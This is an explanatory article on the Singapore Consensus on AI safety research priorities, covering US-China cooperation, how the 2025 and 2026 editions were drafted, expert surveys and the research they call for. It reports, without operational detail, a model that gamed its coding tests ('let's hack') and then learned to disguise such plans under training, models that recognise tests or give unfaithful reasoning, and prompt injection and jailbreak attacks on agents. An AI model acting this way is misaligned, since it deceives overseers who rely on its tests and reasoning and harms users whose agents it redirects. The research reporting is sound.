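# Scientific consensus between rival states on technical AI safety research priorities

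## Why rival states would agree on a list of safety research

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists the technical problems in artificial intelligence (AI) safety that the researchers who wrote it think most need work. Researchers from the United States, China and about ten other countries agreed on the first edition at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, and a second meeting in May 2026 led to a revision. The US and Chinese governments are competing over the same technology, so a shared list is a little surprising.

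Technical AI safety research is work in computer science, engineering or mathematics that aims to make AI systems safer. Some of it addresses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user tells them, including beliefs that are harming the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) links such behaviour to serious incidents among vulnerable people, including suicides. Researchers work on measuring sycophancy before a company releases a model and on training methods that reduce it. Other research concerns AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, for instance by opening web pages or sending messages. An agent may read a page on which someone has hidden an instruction to forward the user's files, and obey it. Defending against this attack, called prompt injection, is a technical problem.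 Both editions of the Singapore Consensus leave out policy research, such as the question of who should pay for the damage. They also keep mainly to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or that developers can adapt to do, a wide range of tasks.

A research agenda sorts problems like these and identifies which should come first. It is useful to anyone deciding how to spend money or working years, such as a funding agency choosing between proposals, a government institute planning its tests, or a doctoral student looking for a topic. Casper and Mindermann hope that their agenda, which is not binding, will inform research funding and standards and prompt competitors to share some information.

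How much, then, do rivals commit to when they agree on one? Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a useful vocabulary, while noting that scholars do not use the words consistently:

- **Coordination**: parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is a statement that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union (EU) signed in Seoul in 2024, which affirmed shared intentions and set up no joint work.
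- **Collaboration**: parties jointly pursue a shared goal, as when the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI systems) ran a testing exercise together.
- **Cooperation**: the wider category that takes in both.

Agreeing on a research agenda takes coordination but little collaboration. Writing the list is a small joint project, but a laboratory in Shanghai and one in California can both agree that prompt injection needs work without ever sharing code. Most arguments for and against working with a rival are about collaboration, so both the objections and the promised benefits apply much less to a shared list.

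### Reasons to cooperate with a rival

The most obvious reason is that some risks cross borders and no single state can manage them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. The clearest parallel in AI is probably the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has published such a model, nobody can recall it, and users in other countries can remove its safeguards. Casper and Mindermann make a similar commercial argument, that a few well-publicised accidents anywhere can turn the public against a technology worldwide.

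Other risks shrink only if both sides act. In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If only one had adopted the rule, the danger from the other's arsenal would have remained. But a country that leads in a technology sometimes has reason to help a rival without getting anything back. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

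Rivals also cooperate to avoid misreading each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries made unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory using certified sensors with a set resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see. An agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities might also reduce misunderstanding, on a much smaller scale, by giving two governments the same terms for what worries them.

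Finally, rival states sometimes cooperate because a project is too expensive for one country, as with the International Space Station and ITER, the international fusion project. Cost gives them little reason to agree on a research agenda, which doesn't require them to pool money. ITER is also a mixed example of pooling, since Bucknall and colleagues put it nine years behind schedule.

These cases show that rivals can cooperate on sensitive technology, but they are a poor guide to how often such cooperation works. Bucknall and colleagues took them from writing about AI safety cooperation, where successes are likely to be over-represented. Their paper also cites an article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman titled *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. It also matters that two of Bucknall's co-authors, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped produce both editions of the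 Singapore Consensus.

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) favours a comparison with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders and still collaborate on safety information and standards. It calls such research or information an "area of mutual interest", because competitors gain from sharing it and lose little. The analogy is useful but limited, because Boeing and Airbus are companies that do not fear each other's armies, and sharing a report on a faulty cargo door does not help anyone build better military aircraft.

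### The case against

Some people think that cooperating with a rival on AI poses unacceptable risks to national security, and someone can hold this view while accepting that AI is dangerous. Their concern starts with the fact that safety work is hard to separate from other AI work. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model safer but also makes it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects capability externalities and list them as one of four risks of joint work. The others are relative gains for the rival, leaks of sensitive information and opportunities for sabotage.

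If states care above all about relative position, and leadership in AI will decide who is stronger, they have no reason to agree on a list of safety research. A gain that both sides share equally is worth nothing to them, and a gain that helps the rival more is a loss, even if everyone's systems become safer. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins", and has warned that efforts to regulate the technology would help China. He was talking about regulation, but the same reasoning easily applies to research.

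A state can want to stay ahead of a rival in AI and also want that rival not to cause a catastrophe. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to make a pathogen, or if developers lose control of a system, the harm could spread beyond the borders of the country that was behind in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, takes roughly this position. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and also writes that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China".

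Some former American officials go further and defend safety talks on national-security grounds, arguing that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The argument is reasonable, but a Chinese official could make the same one about Washington. Which side learns more, and therefore gains more, depends on the subject and on who takes part, so Bucknall and colleagues judge the risk area by area.

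A list of research problems should be among the safer things for rival states to share, because it names what nobody has solved and need not include anyone's methods or test results. A laboratory that pushes hard to include one problem might reveal that it has already encountered that problem, but this would reveal much less than sharing its test results.

The United States and China have many reasons to be suspicious of each other. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies were building more capable models with the most advanced chips, which US-led restrictions keep out of China, and were mostly keeping their best models closed. Chinese developers were seeking worldwide adoption with cheaper open models and had won customers among American firms. The US government accused China of "aggressive, malicious"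 efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China replied that the United States was trying to build a monopoly. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes competition over supply chains and over partners in Southeast Asia. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, finds that both governments increasingly treat AI as strategic infrastructure that needs national control. Even so, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two governments agreed in September to keep talking about AI safety.

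### From Ditchley to Singapore

Scientists took up the subject slightly before governments did. In October 2023, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In the joint statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories called on governments to register powerful models and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

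On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the EU, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. They declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on the safety of the most capable systems. The countries at the summit also agreed to support a common review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report.

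The scientists' dialogues continued in parallel. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants presented their proposed red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice that September, the group called for research into ways for states to check safety claims by developers and possibly by other states (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). It wanted scientists around the world to do this work, with money from many governments and philanthropists. Zhang, one of the dialogues' conveners, said there that governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements in making policy.

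On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to comment on a draft agenda prepared by a committee of eight experts. Five of the eight (Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark) had signed the Ditchley statement, and a sixth, Xue Lan, had taken part in Venice. The core of the group had been reaching agreements with one another for eighteen months, so their consensus is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think than the number of participants might suggest. The Singapore text also dropped the most contentious material, the policies on registration and mandatory shutdown, and kept to technical research, which presumably made it easier to agree on.

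### The International AI Safety Report and its backers

The Singapore Consensus draws much of its material from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The British government, which provides the Report's secretariat, compared it to the assessments of the UN's climate panel (UK Government, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce them, but recommends no specific policies. A research agenda builds on such a review by identifying the work still to be done. For example, in the 2026 edition of the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Casper and Mindermann treat this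 as a research task and call for evaluations that still work on a model that can recognise them.

Both Singapore editions cite the Report's government support, but they count it differently. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues described the Report as "backed by 33 governments". The 33 were 30 countries and three international organisations (the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), each of which had nominated a member of the Report's advisory panel. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann wrote of 29 national governments, which leaves out the organisations. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) confirm in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the same three organisations nominated members again, alongside 29 countries, so the Report lost the support of only one country.

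That country was the United States. The January 2025 panel included Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The February 2026 edition lists the same countries, including China, but not the United States. The change seems to have come late, because in November 2025 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries on the panel for the coming edition. Bengio has said that the US government commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear.

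Government backing for the *International AI Safety Report* is limited. Panel members give technical feedback to the chair and, under the UK Government's notice on the panel, promote the findings at home. The writers keep full discretion over the content, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Although the US government no longer backed the report, researchers at US universities helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The Singapore Consensus never had government signatures, since its contributors speak only for themselves.

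## How the Singapore Consensus was drafted and agreed

No government signed the Singapore Consensus, so its authority comes from who wrote it and how they reached agreement. The procedure was similar both times. A small committee prepared a draft, a larger group commented on it in writing and at a meeting in Singapore, and the writers revised it until they thought most people could accept it.

### The 2025 edition

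The eight members of the planning committee put their draft together from existing agendas, including the International AI Safety Report and lists of research problems from the UK's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those lists are all British or American, but Chinese researchers had some say from the start, because two of the committee's members, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University.

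Participants discussed the draft on 26 April 2025, and further rounds of comments followed. The final text came out on 8 May, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Twelve days is enough to change wording and add or drop topics, but hardly enough to rethink the structure, so the committee's choice of starting material probably mattered more than the day of discussion.

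The organisers also set out to show agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), which hosted the meeting, "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". Max Tegmark, one of the eight, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit earlier that year had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". It was reasonable to want to correct that impression, but people who hold a meeting to demonstrate agreement have a motive to leave disputed points out of the result.

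### The 2026 edition

The organisers called the first edition a living document and kept it open to comments. By February 2026 Singapore was planning a second meeting, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from its digital ministry, MDDI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that ran the meeting, gives three reasons on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*: models had improved, developers were about to deploy many more agents, and misuse was growing.

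All eight committee members stayed on, and six people joined them:

- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large Western developers
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA

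As a result, members from Chinese institutions came to outnumber those from American ones. In 2025, two of the eight members worked at Chinese institutions and three at American ones. In 2026, five of the fourteen worked at Chinese institutions and four at American ones, with three members from Singapore and two from Canada.

The drafting team changed in the same direction. The three lead writers are Stephen Casper at Harvard, Sören Mindermann at Cambridge and Oskar Galeev at Concordia AI. The secretariat came from IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark represents on the committee.

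The group updated the 2025 text to produce the 2026 edition, and describes the process in a copy credited to the steering committee (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The committee and every participant received the draft, which the group revised over several rounds in response to written comments and discussion in person. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting on 18 and 19 May, and the text appeared in July. That left the writers about two months to deal with objections, much longer than they had in 2025.

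### Who took part

Casper and Mindermann list 94 contributors with their employers, in addition to the committee, the writers and the secretariat. They do not say which 13 countries took part, but the employers indicate roughly which ones. Some of the smaller organisations are hard to classify, so the last two rows of the table are approximate.

| Employer | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Universities in Singapore | 10 |
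| Singapore's government | 5 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (4), Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities | 7 |
| Chinese companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI | 5 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | 2 |
| Large Western developers: Anthropic (2), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| AI safety institutes of South Korea (2), Japan and the UK | 4 |
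| EU AI Office, India's IT ministry, UN Development Programme | 3 |
| Non-profit organisations and think tanks | about 34 |
| Others, mostly smaller companies and universities elsewhere | about 18 |

Fourteen of the 94 people listed worked for institutions or companies in mainland China, and several of those companies compete directly with the Western developers on the list. But the list includes nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, from Elon Musk's xAI, or from any Russian institution.

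No US federal body is on the 2026 list either. The closest link to one is Elham Tabassi, who used to work on AI standards at NIST and is now listed under the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Among the Chinese contributors, CAICT is a research academy under the industry ministry, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing. So the Chinese contributors were, on the whole, closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. American officials influenced the text mainly through documents they had published, such as the NIST material that the 2025 draft drew on.

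About a third of the contributors work for non-profits and think tanks, many of which exist because their founders worry about AI. People who think the field exaggerates the danger had less reason to attend. The three organisations behind the secretariat also account for 21 of the roughly 120 people named in the 2026 edition. This makeup, like the core group's long acquaintance, made agreement easier to reach than it would be across the whole field, though it doesn't make the text wrong.

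### What "consensus" means here

Euronews reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended in 2025, which makes the meeting sound more official than it was. Contributors speak only for themselves, so a Huawei employee's presence on the list does not commit Huawei or the Chinese government.

Neither edition mentions a vote, records any dissents, or gives a rule for how many objections it took to remove an item. "Consensus" seems to mean that, after the rounds of comments, the writers judged that a wide range of contributors could accept the text. This is weaker than saying that each contributor endorses each item. A contributor who finds a topic pointless can still choose not to object, because leaving it in does them no harm.

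In their conclusion, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. Both can be true only if "agreement on priorities" means agreement that the topics belong on the list. They also acknowledge that they wrote the text in English, that some parts of the world had no contributors, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. The use of English may matter because Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Two people can therefore accept the same English sentence and have different problems in mind.

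### Agreement without hard choices

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus mostly did not have to rank one topic above another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of shared priorities. A hundred researchers can easily agree on a list that has room for everyone's topic. IMDA describes the first edition as setting out the problems "considered to be of highest priority", but the text does not rank them. The 2026 edition singles out some directions as especially urgent in light of the past year's events, but does not explain how the experts chose them.

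The priorities include, for example, using non-agentic AI systems, which answer questions but do not pursue goals of their own, as guardrails for agents. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the steering committee, has made this his own research programme, and the listed contributors include someone from LawZero, the non-profit he founded to pursue it. The idea may well deserve its place, but a reader cannot tell whether the other contributors think it is among the best in the field or merely saw no reason to object.

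The choice also affects funding. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed offers of money for the "global research projects prioritised through the Consensus". If a funder can pay for only five projects, an unranked list leaves it mostly up to the funder which five to choose.

Representatives of Singapore's IMDA have an answer to this in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, where they write that the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas" and describe it as a shared roadmap and a common language for countries that want to coordinate. They have a point. Suppose a funder wants to pay for a project with one team in Beijing and another in Boston. The funder needs a topic that researchers on both sides already regard as legitimate safety work, and its exact rank matters less. An unranked list is enough for that. A strict ranking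 might also have been out of date by the 2026 meeting.

The Singapore Consensus does include some contentious claims. Its contributors included employees of competing American and Chinese developers, yet Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote that framing AI progress as an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's population. They also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, though this could weaken the document's case for more research.

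Still, the objection is right about the ordering. The Singapore Consensus is decent evidence that researchers in both countries consider these topics worthwhile, but it provides very little evidence about which of them should have priority for new funding.

### Surveys that produce a ranking

The most relevant attempt to have experts rank research directions is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They point out that the 2025 Singapore text and similar overviews do not provide such a ranking.

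They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, drawing on the literature and on conversations with about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so, anonymously. For each area, respondents said on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance**: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
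- **Tractability**: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These six areas came out on top:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
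| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

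Respondents clearly preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The bottom of the ranking is mostly mathematical work on why deep learning behaves as it does.

The numbers in brackets show why the exact order is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area's score would have dropped to about 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The result for hidden abilities is much more reliable, because 16 people rated that area and they largely agreed. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

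The ranking also omits 29 of the 105 areas because they got too few ratings to score. These include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of how well AI systems can automate AI research, which the 2026 Singapore contributors treat as a priority. Someone who reads only the ranking could easily mistake the omitted areas for low priorities.

The ranking also depends heavily on the question asked. Controlling who can get access to a model's systems scored 4.75 for importance, among the highest scores, but only 2.75 for tractability, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. It ranked 44th. That ranking is probably not useful to a government with a billion dollars to spend. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the security company Irregular, addresses this problem by publishing separate top tens for importance and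 cost-effectiveness. Shared tools and procedures rank highest for cost-effectiveness, while the most important items tend to need governments or large institutions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert panel's assessment of 24 risks. The panel put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for each. But ranking risks is not enough to set research priorities, because there may be grave risks that no affordable research project would reduce.

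The survey's main strength is showing where experts disagree, which the Singapore procedure cannot do. O'Brien's respondents were most divided over building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. Twelve people rated this area, and their answers ran towards both ends of the scale. Three members of the Singapore steering committee (Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark) co-wrote a 2024 paper in favour of this approach, which the 2026 edition cites. Building monitoring and verification into hardware was also among the ten most disputed areas, though only seven people rated it. The 2026 edition includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into chips or servers that can provide evidence of how someone used the hardware, among the directions that matter for every policy area. Contributors may have been more united on this than the survey's respondents, or those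 with doubts may have kept quiet.

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about their field, job, experience and type of employer, but not their country, so the answers can't be used to compare Chinese and American priorities. The organisers in Singapore twice had experts from both countries in the same room. They could have asked them to score the draft list anonymously and then published the averages by country, but neither edition contains such scores.

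## What the 2025 and 2026 editions ask researchers to do

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus take their structure from defence in depth, an idea from safety engineering. Engineers assume any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use several to catch what any one of them misses. In *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), Tegmark and colleagues sorted research into three such layers. Developers first assess how much harm a system could do, then build it to behave as intended, and finally monitor it after release and step in when it misbehaves. The 2026 edition adds a fourth layer, societal resilience, for harm that gets past the other three.

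The boundaries are loose, so a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can count as part of the system or as a control on it. It matters more whether the layers fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, as many as one in ten can get past both. Both editions call for research that estimates how likely several controls are to succeed together, which depends largely on whether their failures are related.

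### Assessing risk

Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. One popular benchmark measures whether a model can finish software tasks that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours. Scores are easy to compare, but a model with a high score can still be unreliable at real work, and developers can tune a model to the test. Benchmarks also become uninformative once models get nearly everything right. The contributors want tests that predict real behaviour better, cover many languages and give results that other teams can reproduce.

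Estimating the worst a model could do is even harder. Tests show only the worst behaviour that testers managed to find, and a prompt they didn't try might bring out something worse. In a large public competition that Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Testers can get closer to the worst case by removing a model's tendency to refuse, giving it tools or slightly altering its parameters. Nobody can yet put a confident upper limit on the harm, so the contributors ask for ways to infer abilities that ordinary tests rarely bring out.

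Developers can't easily check before release how months of conversation with a model will affect a lonely user, so the contributors want field trials that start with a small group under controlled conditions and then widen, as drug trials do. Researchers can also look for early signs in public data. The 2026 edition cites a study by Dai and colleagues of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

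### Developing trustworthy systems

Both editions divide development into specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking the result.

Specification is difficult because training rewards a model for answers that score well, and the score never measures exactly what the developer wants. In one case that both editions cite, a model looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. One proposed remedy is the "assistance game", in which the system treats the user's goals as uncertain and tries to learn them. It is unclear how this would work when the user's goals are still forming or the conversation is changing them. The contributors also don't expect research to end disagreement about how AI should behave, and they ask for acceptable ways of handling it, such as voting.

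One of the main problems in building a system is keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Models learn from enormous collections of web text, some of which would help a person make a weapon. A developer can remove that text before training, or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call machine unlearning. Removing the text first seems to work better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, and found the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models treated after training. The best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote the filtering study, so the favourable view of filtering is partly his view of his own work. Researchers still don't know which kinds of knowledge filtering works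 for, or how to filter accurately across many languages.

Developers can check a finished system by attacking it, proving things about it or looking inside it. Attacks are the most practical method, but they can't show that no flaws remain. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, can give much stronger assurance about a piece of AI-written code, but nobody can yet apply it to the overall behaviour of a leading model. Looking inside a model, known as interpretability, means studying how it represents concepts such as deception. Some developers already use interpretability in safety testing, and the contributors want to know when it works better than simpler tests of the model's answers alone.

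### Monitoring and intervening after release

Once a system is in use, a monitor can check what users type, what the model answers, or the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The written reasoning is attractive because people can read it, but it isn't always the real reasoning. Models have chosen "B" because the correct option in a multiple-choice test was always "B", and then given a logical argument for it. Developers can also spoil this kind of monitoring by using it in training. According to the 2025 edition, when the developer of the model that wrote "let's hack" trained it to avoid such plans, the model learned to disguise them instead. The contributors therefore ask for methods that keep written reasoning honest and readable.

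A company that monitors its users for malicious activity may block researchers testing its safeguards, while a careful attacker can avoid detection by spreading the work over several accounts. The contributors want monitoring methods that raise few false alarms, and the 2026 edition adds the aim of finding vulnerable users whom the system may be harming.

Both editions call for research on how weaker but more trusted systems could help people supervise systems that are too capable to check unaided. The 2026 edition warns that developers could also use such methods to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

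### Societal resilience

Resilience grew from one paragraph in the 2025 edition to a full part in 2026. The contributors say they expanded it because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. Teo made a similar point when she opened the 2026 meeting, saying that countries like Singapore should "build resilience, not fear". The change is smaller than it looks because the writers moved several topics from the part on control, including tracking AI-generated content and authenticating agents.

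One of those topics is how to tell whether an image or text came from an AI system. Developers can embed a hidden mark, called a watermark, but people can remove it by altering the file. The contributors compare watermarks to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. They think the largest obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards, a problem that better watermarks would not solve.

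Cyber defence is a harder research problem because a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders gain only if they repair the flaws in time. According to the 2026 edition, new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The contributors therefore want tools that speed up repairs, especially in critical infrastructure.

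Agents need their own infrastructure. Website operators may need to know which agent they are dealing with, who sent it and who is responsible if it causes damage. Companies are converging on digital credentials for this, but compliance is uneven. Some popular agents ignore even "robots.txt" files, in which website operators specify what automated visitors may read.

### What moved up, and what dropped out

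The 2026 contributors give four main reasons for changing the emphasis, the first of which is misuse. They cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. That increase must partly reflect a very low starting number, so a UNICEF figure gives a better sense of scale. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Anthropic also reported that attackers had used its model for largely automated cyberattacks.

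The 2026 edition gives open-weight models their own section, whereas the 2025 edition discussed them mostly in a passage on tampering. The contributors estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. Several developers of closed models say they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological or cyber misuse, and have added safeguards. If open models reach the same abilities within a year, those safeguards mostly delay the risk, which is a good reason to use some of that time to work on resilience.

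Models that notice they are being tested were a minor topic in the 2025 edition. The 2026 contributors describe a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned, because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Developers base decisions about release and safeguards on such tests, so unreliable results can undermine several layers of protection. The contributors ask for tests that give models fewer clues that they are being tested, and for monitoring of suspicious behaviour during testing.

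Developers also increasingly use AI systems internally to supervise other AI systems, including for safety evaluations. Staff may then lose track of how their own checks work, and a supervising model that resembles the model it supervises may have the same faults. The contributors want ways to verify the supervising models. They also want basic statistics that nobody yet measures rigorously, such as how research effort divides between people and AI, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated capabilities work.

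Other topics received less attention in 2026. The 2025 edition had a separate section on AI that is "guaranteed" safe by design, the approach that divided O'Brien's survey respondents. The 2026 edition cut this to a short passage and noted that current methods are not practical for leading models. The 2025 edition said interpretability gave unique access to what happens inside a model, but the 2026 edition says it is unclear how much unique practical value it has. The 2026 edition also dropped the sections on the science of measurement and on editing specific facts or habits in a model.

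The 2026 edition also drops the 2025 passage on preventing unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate another company's closed model. It gives no reason for the cut, which may only have been meant to shorten the text. But the topic is awkward for a group with members from both the United States and China, given the American accusations of capability extraction.

The 2025 edition also stated that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI within several years. Some considered it implausible and others likely. The 2026 edition has no such statement, and refers to "credible fears in the scientific community" about agents spreading online. It repeats that current systems are not capable enough for a loss of control. Experimental evidence had accumulated between the two editions, but neither edition presents evidence that experts had come to agree.

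### Priorities by policy area

The 2026 edition includes a short guide that rearranges the research by the problems officials deal with. Someone who works on child protection, for example, can go straight to the relevant topics.

| Policy area | Examples of the research wanted |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability; AI tools that favour defenders |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker; screening of commercial DNA orders |
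| Child safety and image-based abuse | Filters for abuse material in training data; safeguards that survive retraining |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Measures of sycophancy; trials of effects on mental health |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against prompt injection; ways to trace an agent's actions |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after malicious retraining; tracing of harmful models |
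| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that work on models that recognise them; checks on AI supervisors |

A few items apply to every area, including agreed risk thresholds, secure access for outside testers and shared incident reporting. A risk threshold is a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer or government must act.

In child safety, the guide's contributors consider the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as slow adoption, a lack of common standards, and safeguards that users can remove. A funder who wanted to reduce harm to children might do better to pay for shared filters than for new detection methods.

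### Ten principles for managing agents

The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on AI agents. Unlike the main report, it mostly collects practices that developers and regulators already recommend, and organises them under ten principles. The principles are easiest to follow with an example, such as an agent that pays a company's bills.

Three principles apply mainly when developers design the agent:

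- **Least privilege**: the agent gets only the permissions it needs for the current task, so it can pay an approved invoice but not open a new bank account.
- **Traceable identity**: the agent has its own credentials, which show who authorised it and for what.
- **Auditability**: it leaves records that nobody can secretly alter, so that an investigator can reconstruct a wrong payment.

Three more concern testing and release:

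- **Validated deployment**: the company tests the agent in realistic conditions and gives it only as much freedom as the results justify.
- **Adversarial resilience**: the agent withstands attacks, such as an invoice with hidden instructions to pay someone else.
- **Multi-agent stability**: an error by one agent does not spread through the other agents that rely on its work.

The remaining four apply while the agent is running:

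- **Runtime assurance**: someone checks that the agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it, since its stored memories and inputs keep changing.
- **Interruptibility**: people can stop the agent and reverse what it has done, and the agent cannot disable the controls.
- **Legibility**: people can understand why it chose a payment, as well as see that it made one.
- **Human oversight**: a person makes the decision at set points, for instance before a large or irreversible transfer.

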